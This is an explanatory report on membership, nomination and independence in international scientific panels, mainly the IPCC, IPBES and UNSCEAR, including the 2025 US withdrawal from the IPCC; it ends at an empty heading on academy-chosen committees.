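# Membership, nomination and independence in international scientific panels

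## What is an international scientific panel, and who does what in it?

An international scientific panel, or assessment panel, is a standing body that evaluates existing research for governments but does not make policy. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and Environment Programme (UNEP) founded in 1988. Its counterpart for biodiversity, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), dates from 2012. The experts who write for these panels review published research, judge how strong the evidence is, and report on it in a form that ministries and negotiators can use.

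Anyone who sets up such a panel must decide who picks the experts, and no answer satisfies everybody. Governments may trust experts they helped to choose, while others may trust experts chosen without governments. Skodvin's *Origin and Design* recounts an exchange on this from the mid-1980s, before the IPCC existed. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider doubted that another assessment would be worth the toll on the scientists who had to write it. The Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, who later became the IPCC's first chair, replied that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part. Skodvin also cites the opposite view, held by the scholars Haas and Stevens, that science gains potential influence as it becomes more autonomous from policy.

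The IPCC's founders chose to make it an intergovernmental body rather than an international one. Skodvin defines an international assessment as one that brings together scientists from several countries. In an intergovernmental assessment, the members are states, which have discretion over which scientists they nominate, so scientific merit need not be their main criterion.

The IPCC has become a template, and Hulme and De Pryck, in *Why the Need for This Book?*, list calls for similar bodies on antimicrobial resistance, migration, food systems and chemical pollution. There is no such panel on global catastrophic risk. If created, it would assess research on worldwide harms, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or extreme climate change, and report its findings to governments.

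### The parts of a panel

The table below follows the IPCC's own account of its structure.

| Part | Who belongs to it | What it decides or does |
|---|---|---|
| Plenary | Delegates of 195 member governments, who meet at least once a year | Decides by consensus on the budget, the work programme, the outlines of reports and the rules; elects the bureau; endorses finished reports |
| Focal points | One national office per country | Put forward national experts; send in their government's comments on drafts |
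| Observer organisations | Non-profit bodies and UN agencies that the plenary has admitted | Attend sessions and nominate authors; the decisions stay with governments |
| Bureau | 34 elected scientists, whom the IPCC does not pay | Selects the authors; guides the scientific work between plenaries |
| Authors | Hundreds of volunteers; usually two coordinating lead authors per chapter, one from a developed and one from a developing country | Decide what the chapters say |
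| Reviewers | Experts who put themselves forward, and governments | Comment on drafts, but do not decide the text |
| Review editors | At least two experts per chapter | Check that the authors deal properly with the comments |
| Secretariat | Permanent staff in Geneva, in the WMO's building | Organises meetings; manages the trust fund, which holds governments' contributions, and travel support |
| Technical support units | Staff attached to each working group, whom a host country usually pays | Help the group's leaders to prepare and produce the report |

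The IPCC has three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers mitigation, or ways to limit climate change. Two or more co-chairs and several vice-chairs lead each group and form its own smaller bureau. An executive committee of the IPCC's chair, vice-chairs and co-chairs handles urgent matters between plenaries.

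A weak national focal point can cut a country's scientists off from the process. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, found that in many developing countries a single agency, such as the meteorological department, handled most IPCC correspondence and often failed to pass it on to the ministries of energy or transport. This limited the nomination of authors and reviewers and the spread of results. The IPCC could do little about it without appearing to meddle in a country's domestic affairs. The finding is almost thirty years old and individual countries will have changed since, but the IPCC still reaches each government through one designated office.

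### One report, from outline to approved summary

The report on impacts and adaptation that Working Group II is writing for the IPCC's seventh assessment shows how these parts work together. Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, a report begins with a scoping meeting. Governments, observer organisations and bureau members nominate people to attend, the working group's bureau chooses among the nominees, and the participants draft an outline. The plenary then decides whether to go ahead with the report and, if so, agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget.

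For the current report, governments meeting in plenary in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025 agreed the outlines of all three working group reports but not the dates for finishing them, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). Work went ahead without those dates, and in August 2025 the working group bureaus selected the authors, largely from the nominations of governments and observer organisations.

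The steps that follow are the same for every working group report:

1. The authors write a first draft. Experts review it, normally for eight weeks.
2. The authors revise the chapters in the light of the comments and produce a second draft, together with a first draft of the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that most officials will read. Experts and governments review both at the same time. Each government sends one combined set of comments through its focal point.
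3. The authors prepare final drafts. Governments comment once more in writing on the summary.
4. Delegates meet in a session of the working group, open to all member governments, and go through the summary line by line with the authors until they agree on every sentence.
5. The full plenary accepts the report. It can record substantial disagreements, but it cannot rewrite a summary that the working group has approved.

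The IPCC has three levels of endorsement for different texts. "Approval" applies to the summary and means that governments agree to it line by line. "Acceptance" applies to the chapters and means that governments agree a chapter gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, without having negotiated its wording. Under IPCC rules, the lead authors remain responsible for the content. "Adoption" means section-by-section agreement and applies to the longer part of the Synthesis Report, which draws the working groups' findings together. After a chapter is accepted, its authors may make small editorial corrections but may otherwise change it only to make it consistent with the summary. The summary must in turn be consistent with the facts in the chapters, and the coordinating lead authors advise the delegates on this during the session.

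Governments therefore have most control at the beginning and at the end, and scientists have most control in between. The plenary can still disrupt the middle, because it sets the timetable and the budget. In October 2026, in Addis Ababa, governments failed for the sixth time running to agree when the three reports should appear. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) explains that the dispute is over the global stocktake, the formal review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement, which is due to end in late 2028. One group of countries wants all three reports finished in time for it. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those pressing hardest for the impacts and mitigation reports to come afterwards. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, sets out the four options left to delegates, which put the impacts report between July 2028 and April 2029.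 The case for a later date has some merit, because the early dates give authors less than three years from their selection, and some governments fear that scientists from developing countries would find it hardest to keep up.

Because the plenary works by consensus, a few governments were able to prevent a decision, and the budget stalled too. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that a resumed online session agreed a budget for 2027 on 4 December 2026, a few weeks before funding would have become an urgent problem, and put off the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called the IPCC's announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because work would continue only under very difficult conditions.

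### Why governments did not leave the job to six experts

In 1988 governments already had an alternative, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. An international group of scientists had met in Villach, Austria, in 1985 in their personal capacities and concluded that in the first half of the twenty-first century the world could warm more than ever before in human history. In response, UNEP, the WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, created the Advisory Group in July 1986. Each of the three organisations nominated two experts, and Bolin was one of the six.

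The group's members had excellent reputations, but Agrawala faults its design. It had no specific mandate, no budget and no formal duty to report to national governments, or even to the governing bodies of the three organisations that had created it. One observer likened its members to private consultants to those organisations' heads, and Bolin later said that it had "no money and no muscle". One member, Gordon Goodman, obtained a grant from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a private foundation, for two workshops in 1987. The workshops led to a proposal to cap warming at 0.1°C per decade, although several of the group's six members had little involvement in the meetings held in its name. Agrawala doubts the scientific basis for such general limits and considers the choice of a "tolerable" rate of warming a value judgement that scientists had no special qualification to make.

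The push for an intergovernmental body came mainly from the United States. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had just helped bring about the first treaty on the ozone layer and wanted one on climate. He wrote to the US Secretary of State, but American agencies could not agree on a reply. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. The White House regarded the science as inconclusive and feared expensive measures. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency favoured a treaty, but wanted governments to take part in an assessment first. An "intergovernmental mechanism" gave the Department of Energy official experts, the White House a delay, and the other two a step towards a treaty. The WMO's Executive Council adopted the idea in mid-1987, and the new panel held its first session in November 1988.

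Historians differ on how much of this was about control. Skodvin thinks the US government probably wanted more control over any discussion of cutting emissions, and points out that an American official chaired the first working group on policy responses. A literature review hosted by Open Philanthropy says more bluntly that governments created the IPCC to "reassert governmental control" over the science. Agrawala allows for these motives but adds a practical one. Limiting emissions would affect whole economies, so a treaty needed wide support from governments, which experts who spoke only for themselves could not provide. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the treaty negotiations, told Agrawala that many officials had learned about the problem because the panel was intergovernmental, and that this had made them readier to negotiate. Ripert had also held a post in the IPCC, which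 is a reason to discount his testimony a little.

The drawback was a lasting suspicion that politicians negotiate the summaries, which Agrawala says has at times damaged the summaries' credibility. The Advisory Group had no money, no specific mandate and a very narrow audience, and any one of these faults might have made it fail even if governments had chosen every member. Its failure therefore does not prove that expert-run panels do not work.

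### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Scholars commonly judge assessments by three qualities, which Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, define as follows.

- Credibility is whether a user sees the information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Most users cannot check this for themselves, so they go by who took part and how the work was done.
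- Relevance, which the paper calls salience, is whether the information bears on a choice the user actually faces, and arrives in time for it.
- Legitimacy is whether the user sees the process as unbiased and fair, with due regard for the values and concerns of different parties.

Credibility, relevance and legitimacy are all judgements by particular audiences, so a climate modeller may find a report credible while a finance ministry finds it illegitimate. Cash and colleagues argue that an assessment must reach a minimum on each quality, and that a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s fell short on relevance because it addressed questions that held little interest for the parties to the biodiversity treaty, who largely ignored it. The early IPCC faced doubts about its legitimacy when participants from developing countries asked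 why so few of their scientists were involved.

Improving one of these qualities can also weaken another. Involving officials makes experts more likely to answer useful questions, but it can reduce credibility by making the science look biased. On this reading, the Advisory Group had credible members but little relevance or legitimacy, and the intergovernmental design gave up some credibility to gain both.

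A journal article from the same research group, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), made the framework widely known. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, it rests on more than 30 case studies. However, the cases in the 2002 paper concern water management, farming research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries, so they support the general idea better than they support any precise claim about panels in which 195 governments must agree.

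### Four meanings of "independent"

People who call for an independent panel can mean different things. Often they mean one that is independent of governments, in which no ministry nominates the experts, instructs them or approves their text. The Advisory Group had this independence and the IPCC does not, although the IPCC's scientists, rather than its member governments, make the final selection of authors.

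Independence from funders is separate from independence from governments. The Advisory Group was free of governments, but it could hold its 1987 workshops only because a private foundation paid for them. The IPCC does not pay its authors and bureau members, so an employer or a government usually pays for their time.

The IPCC allows people who work for companies to serve as experts, and holds that experts from industry and campaigning organisations can bring a valuable perspective. This does not guarantee independence from industry, which would require that no expert has a financial stake in what the report finds. The IPCC relies instead on disclosure, and its conflict-of-interest policy requires individuals to declare circumstances that could lead "a reasonable person" to question their objectivity.

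The hardest kind of independence to secure is from one's own professional commitments, such as a theory an expert has defended for years or a policy they have campaigned for. The bureau looks for authors known for their publications, so many of them assess research they have contributed to. The IPCC procedures address a small part of this problem by barring review editors from acting as authors or reviewers of the same material. For review, they define "independent experts" only as people who did not help to prepare the chapter. Such a reviewer may still work for a ministry or an oil company, or be the closest collaborator of the chapter's authors.

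Government officials have professional commitments too. The US Department of Energy complained that officials had not prepared the Villach report. In the early 1980s, the department had run its own climate assessment, which competed with the Villach workshops for many of the same scientists. Agrawala suspects that this rivalry partly motivated the complaint.

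## How do government nominations turn into a list of authors?

Governments may propose authors for an IPCC report, but scientists choose among them. Under the IPCC procedures, the co-chairs of a working group ask for names, and governments, observer organisations and bureau members may nominate experts. The working group's bureau then selects the coordinating lead authors, lead authors and review editors. It normally chooses from the nominees, but it may also pick "other experts as appropriate, known through their publications and works". Under this rule, a government cannot keep an expert out by refusing to nominate them. The clause seems to be a fallback in practice, since the IPCC described all 664 experts it appointed in August 2025 as nominees of governments or observer organisations.

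The bureau has to aim for teams that meet four criteria:

- a range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views and expertise
- representation of the world's regions, with at least one author per chapter, and normally two or more, from developing countries
- a mixture of people with and without experience of the IPCC
- a balance of men and women.

Only the regional criterion has a numerical requirement, so the bureau has wide discretion over the rest. Some criteria respond to past criticism. According to Hughes's *The Order of Scientific Assessment*, the mix of veterans and newcomers became pressing during author selection for the fifth assessment, after emails from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit became public. The emails reinforced a suspicion that a few long-serving members kept critical science out of the reports.

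After selecting the authors, the bureau reports to the plenary on how it chose them and how far the selection met the criteria. Member governments can offer "general guidance and review", but the procedures contain no step at which a single government can remove a name. The chosen authors may enlist contributing authors, who need no nomination and supply a paragraph or a page on their specialism. Governments used to nominate expert reviewers too, until the working groups began to let reviewers sign up through their websites. The plenary accepted this change in the IPCC (2011) decisions on procedure.

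### How Working Group III chose 222 people in 2025

Working Group III, which covers mitigation, has published an unusually full timetable of its latest selection in the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2025). The call for nominations opened on 7 March 2025 and closed on 17 April. Bureau members helped run seventeen webinars for particular regions and groups, including one for Indigenous Peoples. The first was on 31 March, so a scientist who heard of the call there had seventeen days left to apply, or fewer if the national focal point had set an earlier deadline.

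The secretariat received 1,211 nominations for the group's report. The bureau then worked through them as follows.

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 17–21 April | The technical support unit compiled the nominations and mapped the nominees' expertise, using keywords that the bureau had agreed beforehand |
| 21 April–30 May | Bureau members ranked the nominees independently of one another |
| 2–3 June | The bureau met online to discuss candidates for coordinating lead author |
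| 25 June | The bureau met online to discuss lead authors |
| 30 June–2 July | The bureau met in Geneva and settled the chapter teams |

The keywords helped bureau members match nominees to the report's fifteen chapters. In the ranking stage, members sought one coordinating lead author, four lead authors and one review editor for each chapter. They ranked the candidates separately before discussing them, so no senior colleague could set the list at the outset. For coordinating lead authors, the bureau also considered whether a candidate could manage an international team. The finished teams have about fifteen people each.

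Of the 222 people selected, 92 (about 41 per cent) were women and 133 (about 60 per cent) were new to the IPCC. Women had made up 37 per cent of the nominations, and newcomers 56 per cent. The bureau therefore raised each share by only a few points. At least on the traits that the IPCC counts, whoever makes the nominations does a good deal to determine the makeup of the final list.

Hughes found that in the two previous assessments, all three working groups compared nominees' scientific merit by how much they had published and how often others cited them. They often used the h-index, which combines the two in a single number. For the fifth assessment, Working Group II also asked respected scientists about young candidates its bureau did not know. Bureaus or their staff sometimes contacted people informally before the selection to encourage them or to discuss a leading role.

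Outsiders can reconstruct only part of the selection process. Adam Standring, in a chapter of De Pryck and Hulme's *Part II* (2022), welcomes the figures the IPCC now releases but still finds the selection opaque, because informal practice and pre-selection within countries also shape the teams. Working Group III's timetable is an improvement, but it does not include the rankings or the reasons for any choice.

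Across all three working groups, the bureaus selected 664 people from 3,771 nominees, or about 18 per cent. The rate was higher for the sixth assessment (25 per cent, 721 of 2,858) and the fifth (23 per cent, 831 of 3,598), which both had fewer nominees and more places.

### The IPBES rule and its 20 per cent limit

IPBES also separates nomination from selection, but it reserves most of the places for experts whom governments have nominated. Its Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, a scientific committee of 25 members elected by the plenary, chooses the authors. IPBES asks governments to nominate experts and invites stakeholders to present names, but under its procedures "experts selected from those presented by relevant stakeholders should not exceed twenty per cent".

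A stakeholder here means a qualified scientific organisation, centre of excellence or other institution known for its expertise, which can include experts on indigenous and local knowledge. The limit depends on who nominated an expert, not on who employs them. A university ecologist nominated by a ministry counts towards the governments' share, so a team made up entirely of academics could satisfy the rule.

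The wording sets a maximum share of stakeholder nominees but no minimum, so a team with none would comply. The IPBES guide for people who work on assessments instead describes a split in which governments nominate 80 per cent of the selected experts and organisations nominate 20 per cent. Someone who read only the guide could easily mistake the maximum for a target.

IPBES differs from the IPCC in two other ways that affect government control. First, it has no clause that lets selectors add well-published experts from outside the lists. If a team lacks a region, a gender or a field of expertise, its leaders can look for more people, but those experts must then obtain a nomination retroactively. Second, the application form gives each nominator a veto. An expert fills it in online and names a government or organisation, which receives an email and must approve the application before it counts.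 A ministry can therefore block an application by ignoring the email, without giving a reason. The expert can turn to an organisation instead, but then competes for the smaller share of places given to organisations' nominees.

The IPBES criteria otherwise resemble those of the IPCC, but they add diversity of knowledge systems, including indigenous and local knowledge, and leave out the mix of veterans and newcomers.

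### Where a government can filter experts

A focal point can exclude a country's scientists by not nominating anyone. Hughes reports the results of an IPCC survey that asked member governments about nominations for the fourth assessment. Only 38 of 194 replied. Of the 22 that were developing countries or economies in transition, half had nominated nobody, whereas more than 90 per cent of the developed countries had nominated someone. Governments that answer surveys are probably more engaged, so the real share that nominated nobody was probably higher. Much of this seems to result from a lack of staff, which an IPCC committee had reported as a problem as early as 1992.

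A focal point that does issue a call can select among the people who answer it. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, an analysis for Carbon Brief, writes that the focal point assesses the applications and sends a subset to the IPCC. But for the fifth assessment, the British government had a small panel of experts review the 154 applications it received, then forwarded all of them. Britain's selection was less visible in the IPCC's early years, when, according to Hughes, many of its nominees were scientists whom officials already knew through government-commissioned research.

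It is much harder to establish whether governments reject experts for political reasons. The best-known complaint appears in the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of the IPCC by a body that represents national science academies. In the passage that Hughes quotes, scientists from developing countries objected that their focal points did not nominate the right people. They said that either the officials did not know who the best scientists were, or "political considerations are given more weight than scientific qualifications". The IPCC (2018) account of its response mentions a guidance document to help focal points identify the best experts. This is useful to officials who do not know their country's scientists, but it will do little to stop officials who know them well from choosing the loyal ones.

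Standring adds that pre-selection can become a political conflict within a country. Ministries, universities and government institutes may each claim to have the real expertise, and officials may ask whether a candidate is likely to agree with government policy. He bases this last point on Gustafsson and Lidskog's research on IPBES and argues that the same principle holds for the IPCC.

Governments can filter applicants before nominating them, and some insiders say they do, but nobody can say how often. The IPCC's statistics cover only the names that reach the secretariat, so they omit any applicant whom a focal point has dropped. A fair test would compare each country's applicants with the people its government forwarded.

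Governments can also refuse to let scientists they employ attend a meeting, or decline to pay for a scientist's travel, even after the bureau has chosen that person on merit.

### The United States in 2025

The United States used to run one of the more formal national processes, described in Inside Climate News' *Some US Scientists Stick with the IPCC Despite the Administration Pulling Out* (2025). The government began its search for authors with a notice in the Federal Register, its official journal. The Global Change Research Program, which coordinates climate science across fifteen federal agencies, organised American participation and funded scientists' travel. The State Department nominated the experts.

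This process broke down just before the call for the seventh assessment. In February 2025, the Trump administration refused to let the State Department's delegation travel to the plenary in Hangzhou, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Merner (2025) wrote in *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting* that a stop-work order also kept federal scientists away. Katherine Calvin, then NASA's chief scientist and a co-chair of Working Group III, did not attend. NASA also cut its funding for the support staff who were to help with that group's report. The State Department then cancelled the federal nomination process, according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*.

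In March 2025, ten American institutions that already had observer status at the IPCC, including Princeton, Yale, Rutgers and the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, stepped in and formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC. The American Geophysical Union (AGU), which Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* (2025) calls the world's largest association of Earth and space scientists, agreed to host the alliance and provided a web portal for applications.

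The alliance's portal opened on 20 March, according to AGU's *New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens critical nomination access* (2025), and applicants had only until 4 April. According to slides from an information session, the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC's *Nominations for Seventh Assessment Report of IPCC*, American citizens and people who worked at American institutions could apply, and the alliance intended to nominate those with appropriate experience. The alliance told applicants that a nomination was not an endorsement and did not promise them travel money. It also urged them to use any government process that might still open before the IPCC's own deadline.

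None did. The alliance submitted 284 nominations in April, according to AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts*, although one of the alliance's statements gives the number as 282.

The IPCC announced its selection in August. Tandon counts 55 authors based at American institutions, second only to the United Kingdom's 59. Inside Climate News, also using IPCC records, counts 46 American researchers. The two sources probably define an American author differently, since Tandon goes by where people work and many authors work outside their country of citizenship. Some of the 55 may also have come through other nominators. Future Earth, an international research network with observer status, lists several of its nominees whom the IPCC selected as authors.

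Tandon counted 74 American authors in the sixth assessment, so the number fell by about a quarter. The American share of all authors fell from roughly 10 per cent to 8 per cent. Pamela McElwee, the Rutgers professor who chairs the alliance, told Inside Climate News that lost federal support could not explain the whole drop, and that the drop did not worry her because it made room for others. She has a point, since the IPCC appointed fewer people overall and more of them came from developing countries. But she also said the American total was as high as in the previous cycle, which Tandon's figures contradict.

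The US government continued to withdraw from the IPCC after the selection. The United States missed both IPCC plenaries in 2025, its first absences since the panel was founded. In January 2026 the administration announced that it intended to leave the IPCC. The alliance replied that more than 70 American citizens and US-based experts would continue to serve, including some who work on other IPCC reports and committees. By then the alliance had also nominated 33 experts for a separate report on methods for removing and storing carbon dioxide.

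### What the observer route can and cannot replace

The observer route lets scientists be nominated even if their government refuses or its focal point never answers. Without it, American scientists could have taken part only if foreign governments had nominated them or the bureau had picked them from outside the lists.

The route worked at such short notice because the ten institutions already had observer status, which only the plenary can grant, and the support of a large scientific society with staff to handle the applications. Scientists in a poorer country with an unresponsive focal point have fewer such institutions to turn to. Hughes notes that some have been nominated through an international organisation or the focal point of a developed country, which leaves them dependent on contacts abroad.

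Nomination through observers would also have worked less well under the IPBES rule. A 20 per cent limit on 664 places would have left 132 for the nominees of all non-governmental bodies. If all 55 US-based authors had come through observers, they would have filled more than two-fifths of those places. The limit preserves governments' stake in the panel, but it is most restrictive when a large government withdraws and its scientists need observers to nominate them.

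A university also cannot give a government scientist permission to take part. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a federal agency, had eight authors in the sixth assessment. Tandon found one in the seventh, and the IPCC listed that person as having retired at the end of April 2025. Job losses or scientists' own caution may account for some of this fall, but it is far steeper than the fall in US authors overall.

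Travel is a smaller obstacle. The alliance and the AGU have raised money for it, and philanthropic support has allowed the five Americans writing the IPCC's special report on cities to attend meetings in person. One of them, Kevin Gurney, said early on that he would pay for himself if he had to.

A seat in the plenary is harder to replace. American authors can still draft chapters, but their universities have no say when delegates agree on an outline, a timetable or a summary. A government in the room can block a text. "Every country has a sort of veto," Robert Vautard of Working Group I told reporters, in remarks carried by SpaceDaily. Kristie Ebi, a public health researcher who held a leadership role in earlier IPCC reports, said with regret that American absence "binds our hands in terms of the influence on the direction of the report". But Scientific American's *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists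 to Skip Key Climate Meeting* reported that some advocates thought the Americans' absence from Hangzhou might help, especially if they would have opposed finishing the reports in time for the global stocktake.

McElwee herself worried about what might happen to the authors after their selection. She wanted them to have support, and no federal instructions about what they could do. A nomination from a university offers little protection against an employer or a funder. Calvin's case suggests that a government's power over authors is also limited. The administration dismissed her from NASA in March 2025, but she stayed on as co-chair of Working Group III, and the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said he could see "no route to her leaving that role".

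## What if the members are state delegates, or are chosen by academies?

At the IPCC and IPBES, scientists choose from the names that governments and organisations put forward. In the state-delegation model, each member state sends its own scientists and nobody else can refuse them. In the academy model, national or international science academies choose the experts.

The longest-running example of state delegation is the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). The UN General Assembly set it up in 1955, when fallout from nuclear weapons tests was alarming the public. It estimates how much ionising radiation people receive and how that affects their health, but it has no power to set safety standards.

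### Who sits on UNSCEAR

Governments disagreed about the membership from the beginning. India and the Soviet Union wanted to add neutral and communist states, including mainland China. A compromise with the United States let in Argentina, Belgium, Egypt and Mexico, bringing the total to 15. The committee grew to 20 states in the 1970s, 21 in 1986 when China joined, 27 in 2011 and 31 in 2021.

Each government names one scientist as its representative and can add alternates and advisers. Governments have no common procedure for choosing them, and many come from government radiation agencies or nuclear research centres. Gillian Hirth, who chaired the committee from 2019, worked for Australia's radiation safety agency. Sarah Baatout, who was elected chair (UN Information Service, 2024), works at the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre.

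About 180 scientists from 30 member states and ten international organisations attended the 2024 session. According to a 2019 UN General Assembly record, the UN can pay for one representative per state, so a government that wants to send more must pay for them itself. Even so, Hirth told delegates that only 25 of the then 27 members attended in 2019 (United Nations, *Fourth Committee Approves Draft Resolution on Effects of Atomic Radiation*).

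Expert groups and the secretariat prepare UNSCEAR's drafts, and the national delegations discuss and approve them at an annual session in Vienna. The findings then go to the General Assembly, which does not negotiate them line by line as governments do with an IPCC summary. A government therefore influences the text mainly through its choice of scientist.

### The argument over new members

The UN General Assembly decides which states may join UNSCEAR, and the process is slow. Under the Assembly's *Effects of atomic radiation* (2019), the Secretary-General submits a list of interested states once every ten years. Each listed state sends a scientist as an observer, who must outline in the first year what the country could contribute. The Assembly decides in the fourth year, after hearing UNSCEAR's advice. Algeria, Iran, Norway and the United Arab Emirates joined in 2021 from the first list,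 submitted in 2017. The next list is due in 2027, so on the same timetable no other state will join before about 2031.

The United States tried to add a political test to this procedure. Its amendment, set out in the UN General Assembly's *Effects of atomic radiation* (2018), would have required the Assembly to consider Articles 1 and 2 of the UN Charter when admitting a state. Those articles cover matters such as the peaceful settlement of disputes and have nothing to do with radiation science. The Assembly's Fourth Committee rejected the amendment by 17 votes to 7, with 114 abstentions, according to the General Assembly's report on the votes. Russia, China, India and Iran voted against it, while Britain, France and Japan abstained. Delegates then voted 136 to 2 to keep the original paragraph, with Israel and the United States opposed.

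The amendment named no country, but Iran was probably the target. When the four states' admission came up in November 2021, Israel dissociated itself from Iran's membership, citing violations of nuclear restrictions. The American delegate said that joining the consensus did not mean endorsing Iran, according to the United Nations' *Members Approve 20 Texts Spanning Decolonization Matters, Occupied Palestinian Territory, Other Topics*. In its reply, *EoP on Draft Resolution on the UN Scientific Committee* (2021), Iran criticized Israel's own nuclear arsenal and said it wanted to work with UNSCEAR to improve the training of its personnel. None of the three governments discussed the competence of Iran's scientists.

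The United States also had a practical objection, which UNSCEAR shared, that more members mean more work and higher travel costs for a small secretariat. In 2018 the committee had already had to postpone its annual session, partly because UNEP, which runs the secretariat, had failed to appoint a new Secretary. The delegates asked the UN's internal oversight office to investigate the recruitment and to consider whether UNEP was the right body to serve them. The General Assembly now requires a full review of the finances and a suitably stronger secretariat before the committee can add more members.

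### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 in the Soviet Union, a founding member of UNSCEAR. Belarus and Ukraine, where much of the worst contamination fell, became members in their own right only in 2011. By then the committee had completed its main assessments of the accident, in 1988, 2000 and 2008. Belarusian and Ukrainian scientists contributed to this work, but their governments had no delegations to take part in approving it.

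The 2008 assessment found that 134 plant and emergency workers had suffered acute radiation sickness and that 28 of them died within months. It also found more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people exposed as children or teenagers, many probably caused by radioactive iodine in milk. But the committee declined to estimate how many of the millions of people who had received low doses would eventually die, because it considered the uncertainties unacceptable. Critics of nuclear power saw this as a way to keep a large number out of the record. The committee's scientific argument was reasonable, since multiplying a tiny, uncertain risk by a huge population produces a figure that no health study could confirm. However, readers could easily take the lack of an estimate to mean that low doses caused no deaths.

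Membership gave Belarus a more direct part in later work. Its delegate told the Fourth Committee in 2019 that Belarus had helped prepare a new UNSCEAR study of thyroid cancer and was a co-author. The study attributed to radiation roughly a quarter (range 7 to 50 per cent) of the cases among young people who had stayed in the affected areas.

UNSCEAR moved faster after the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. By late 2012 its chair had reported preliminary findings of no health effects, according to the United Nations' *Fourth Committee Approves Resolution Endorsing Scientific Committee's Intention to Conclude Assessment*. In its full assessment, published in 2014, UNSCEAR expected no discernible rise in cancer rates among the general public, though it did not rule out some extra thyroid cancers among the most exposed children.

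Several civil society groups asked for a revision. Alfred Meyer of Physicians for Social Responsibility delivered their joint statement before the Fourth Committee met in October 2014, according to Human Rights Now, a Tokyo-based organisation. Delegates approved that year's text on UNSCEAR without a vote, according to the United Nations account of the meeting. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, an anti-nuclear doctors' federation, had objected that UNSCEAR took its estimate of the radioactive release from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, a state nuclear research body, although independent researchers had published a higher one.

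UNSCEAR revised its assessment in March 2021, using newer measurements and more realistic models, but not in the direction the critics wanted. Many of its dose estimates were lower than before. It attributed the large number of thyroid cancers found in Fukushima's children mainly to sensitive ultrasound screening, which detects tumours that would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Do nuclear states dominate the committee?

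Countries with nuclear power or nuclear weapons are overrepresented among UNSCEAR's members. In 2025, 22 of its 31 member states had working nuclear power stations, or about 70 per cent, compared with about 16 per cent of all UN members. Seven of the nine countries with nuclear weapons belong to it. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out more than 450 nuclear tests, and the Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67, are not members. Non-members can send data, and by 2023, according to the UN Information Service, 53 countries had contributed to a survey of public exposure, but the committee still lacked data from Africa, Latin America and Asia.

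Some of this imbalance is hard to avoid, because countries with reactors employ most of the world's radiation specialists. Their governments can also have a stake in the findings. In *Effects of Atomic Radiation* (2021), India praised UNSCEAR's work for helping to dispel "unfounded fears" that feed public opposition to nuclear energy. In 2019, India's delegate had questioned the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely safe. Regulators base most radiation limits on this model, and a less strict one could make nuclear power cheaper.

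UNSCEAR's defenders reply that the bodies responsible for protecting people rely on its estimates. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Health Organization have both said that safety standards could not be developed or maintained without its work. Pakistan uses the reports to write national regulations, and Ukraine uses them to assess long-term cancer risk after Chernobyl. The *EU Statement* (2025) again commended the committee. This reliance shows that the estimates are useful but does not show that they are correct, and the IAEA also has a mandate to promote nuclear energy.

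The committee's conclusions are better evidence. If nuclear governments were steering the science, they would most want a finding that low doses of radiation are harmless. But UNSCEAR's 2021 review of how radiation causes cancer found good justification for continuing to use a model with no threshold below which radiation is harmless. UNSCEAR has also confirmed that radon, a natural radioactive gas, causes lung cancer, which is an unwelcome finding for operators of uranium mines. The mixture of members may help, since the United States and the Soviet Union both had delegations throughout the Cold War and neither could write the estimates alone.

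That protection would weaken if several governments came to favour the same fringe view. In *The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection will have long-term consequences*, von Hippel (2026) argues that the American government is giving visibility to a theory that low doses of radiation are good for health. He does not discuss UNSCEAR, but under its rules a government could appoint a representative who believes that theory. No selection committee could object, so the other delegations could only try to win the argument.

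Governments may also prefer a panel whose members they choose. Russia, Britain and France all send delegations to UNSCEAR. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *UN Committee Advances Study of Nuclear War Effects Without US Support* (2024) reports that in November 2024 they cast the only votes against an independent UN panel on the effects of nuclear war.

### How academies choose a committee

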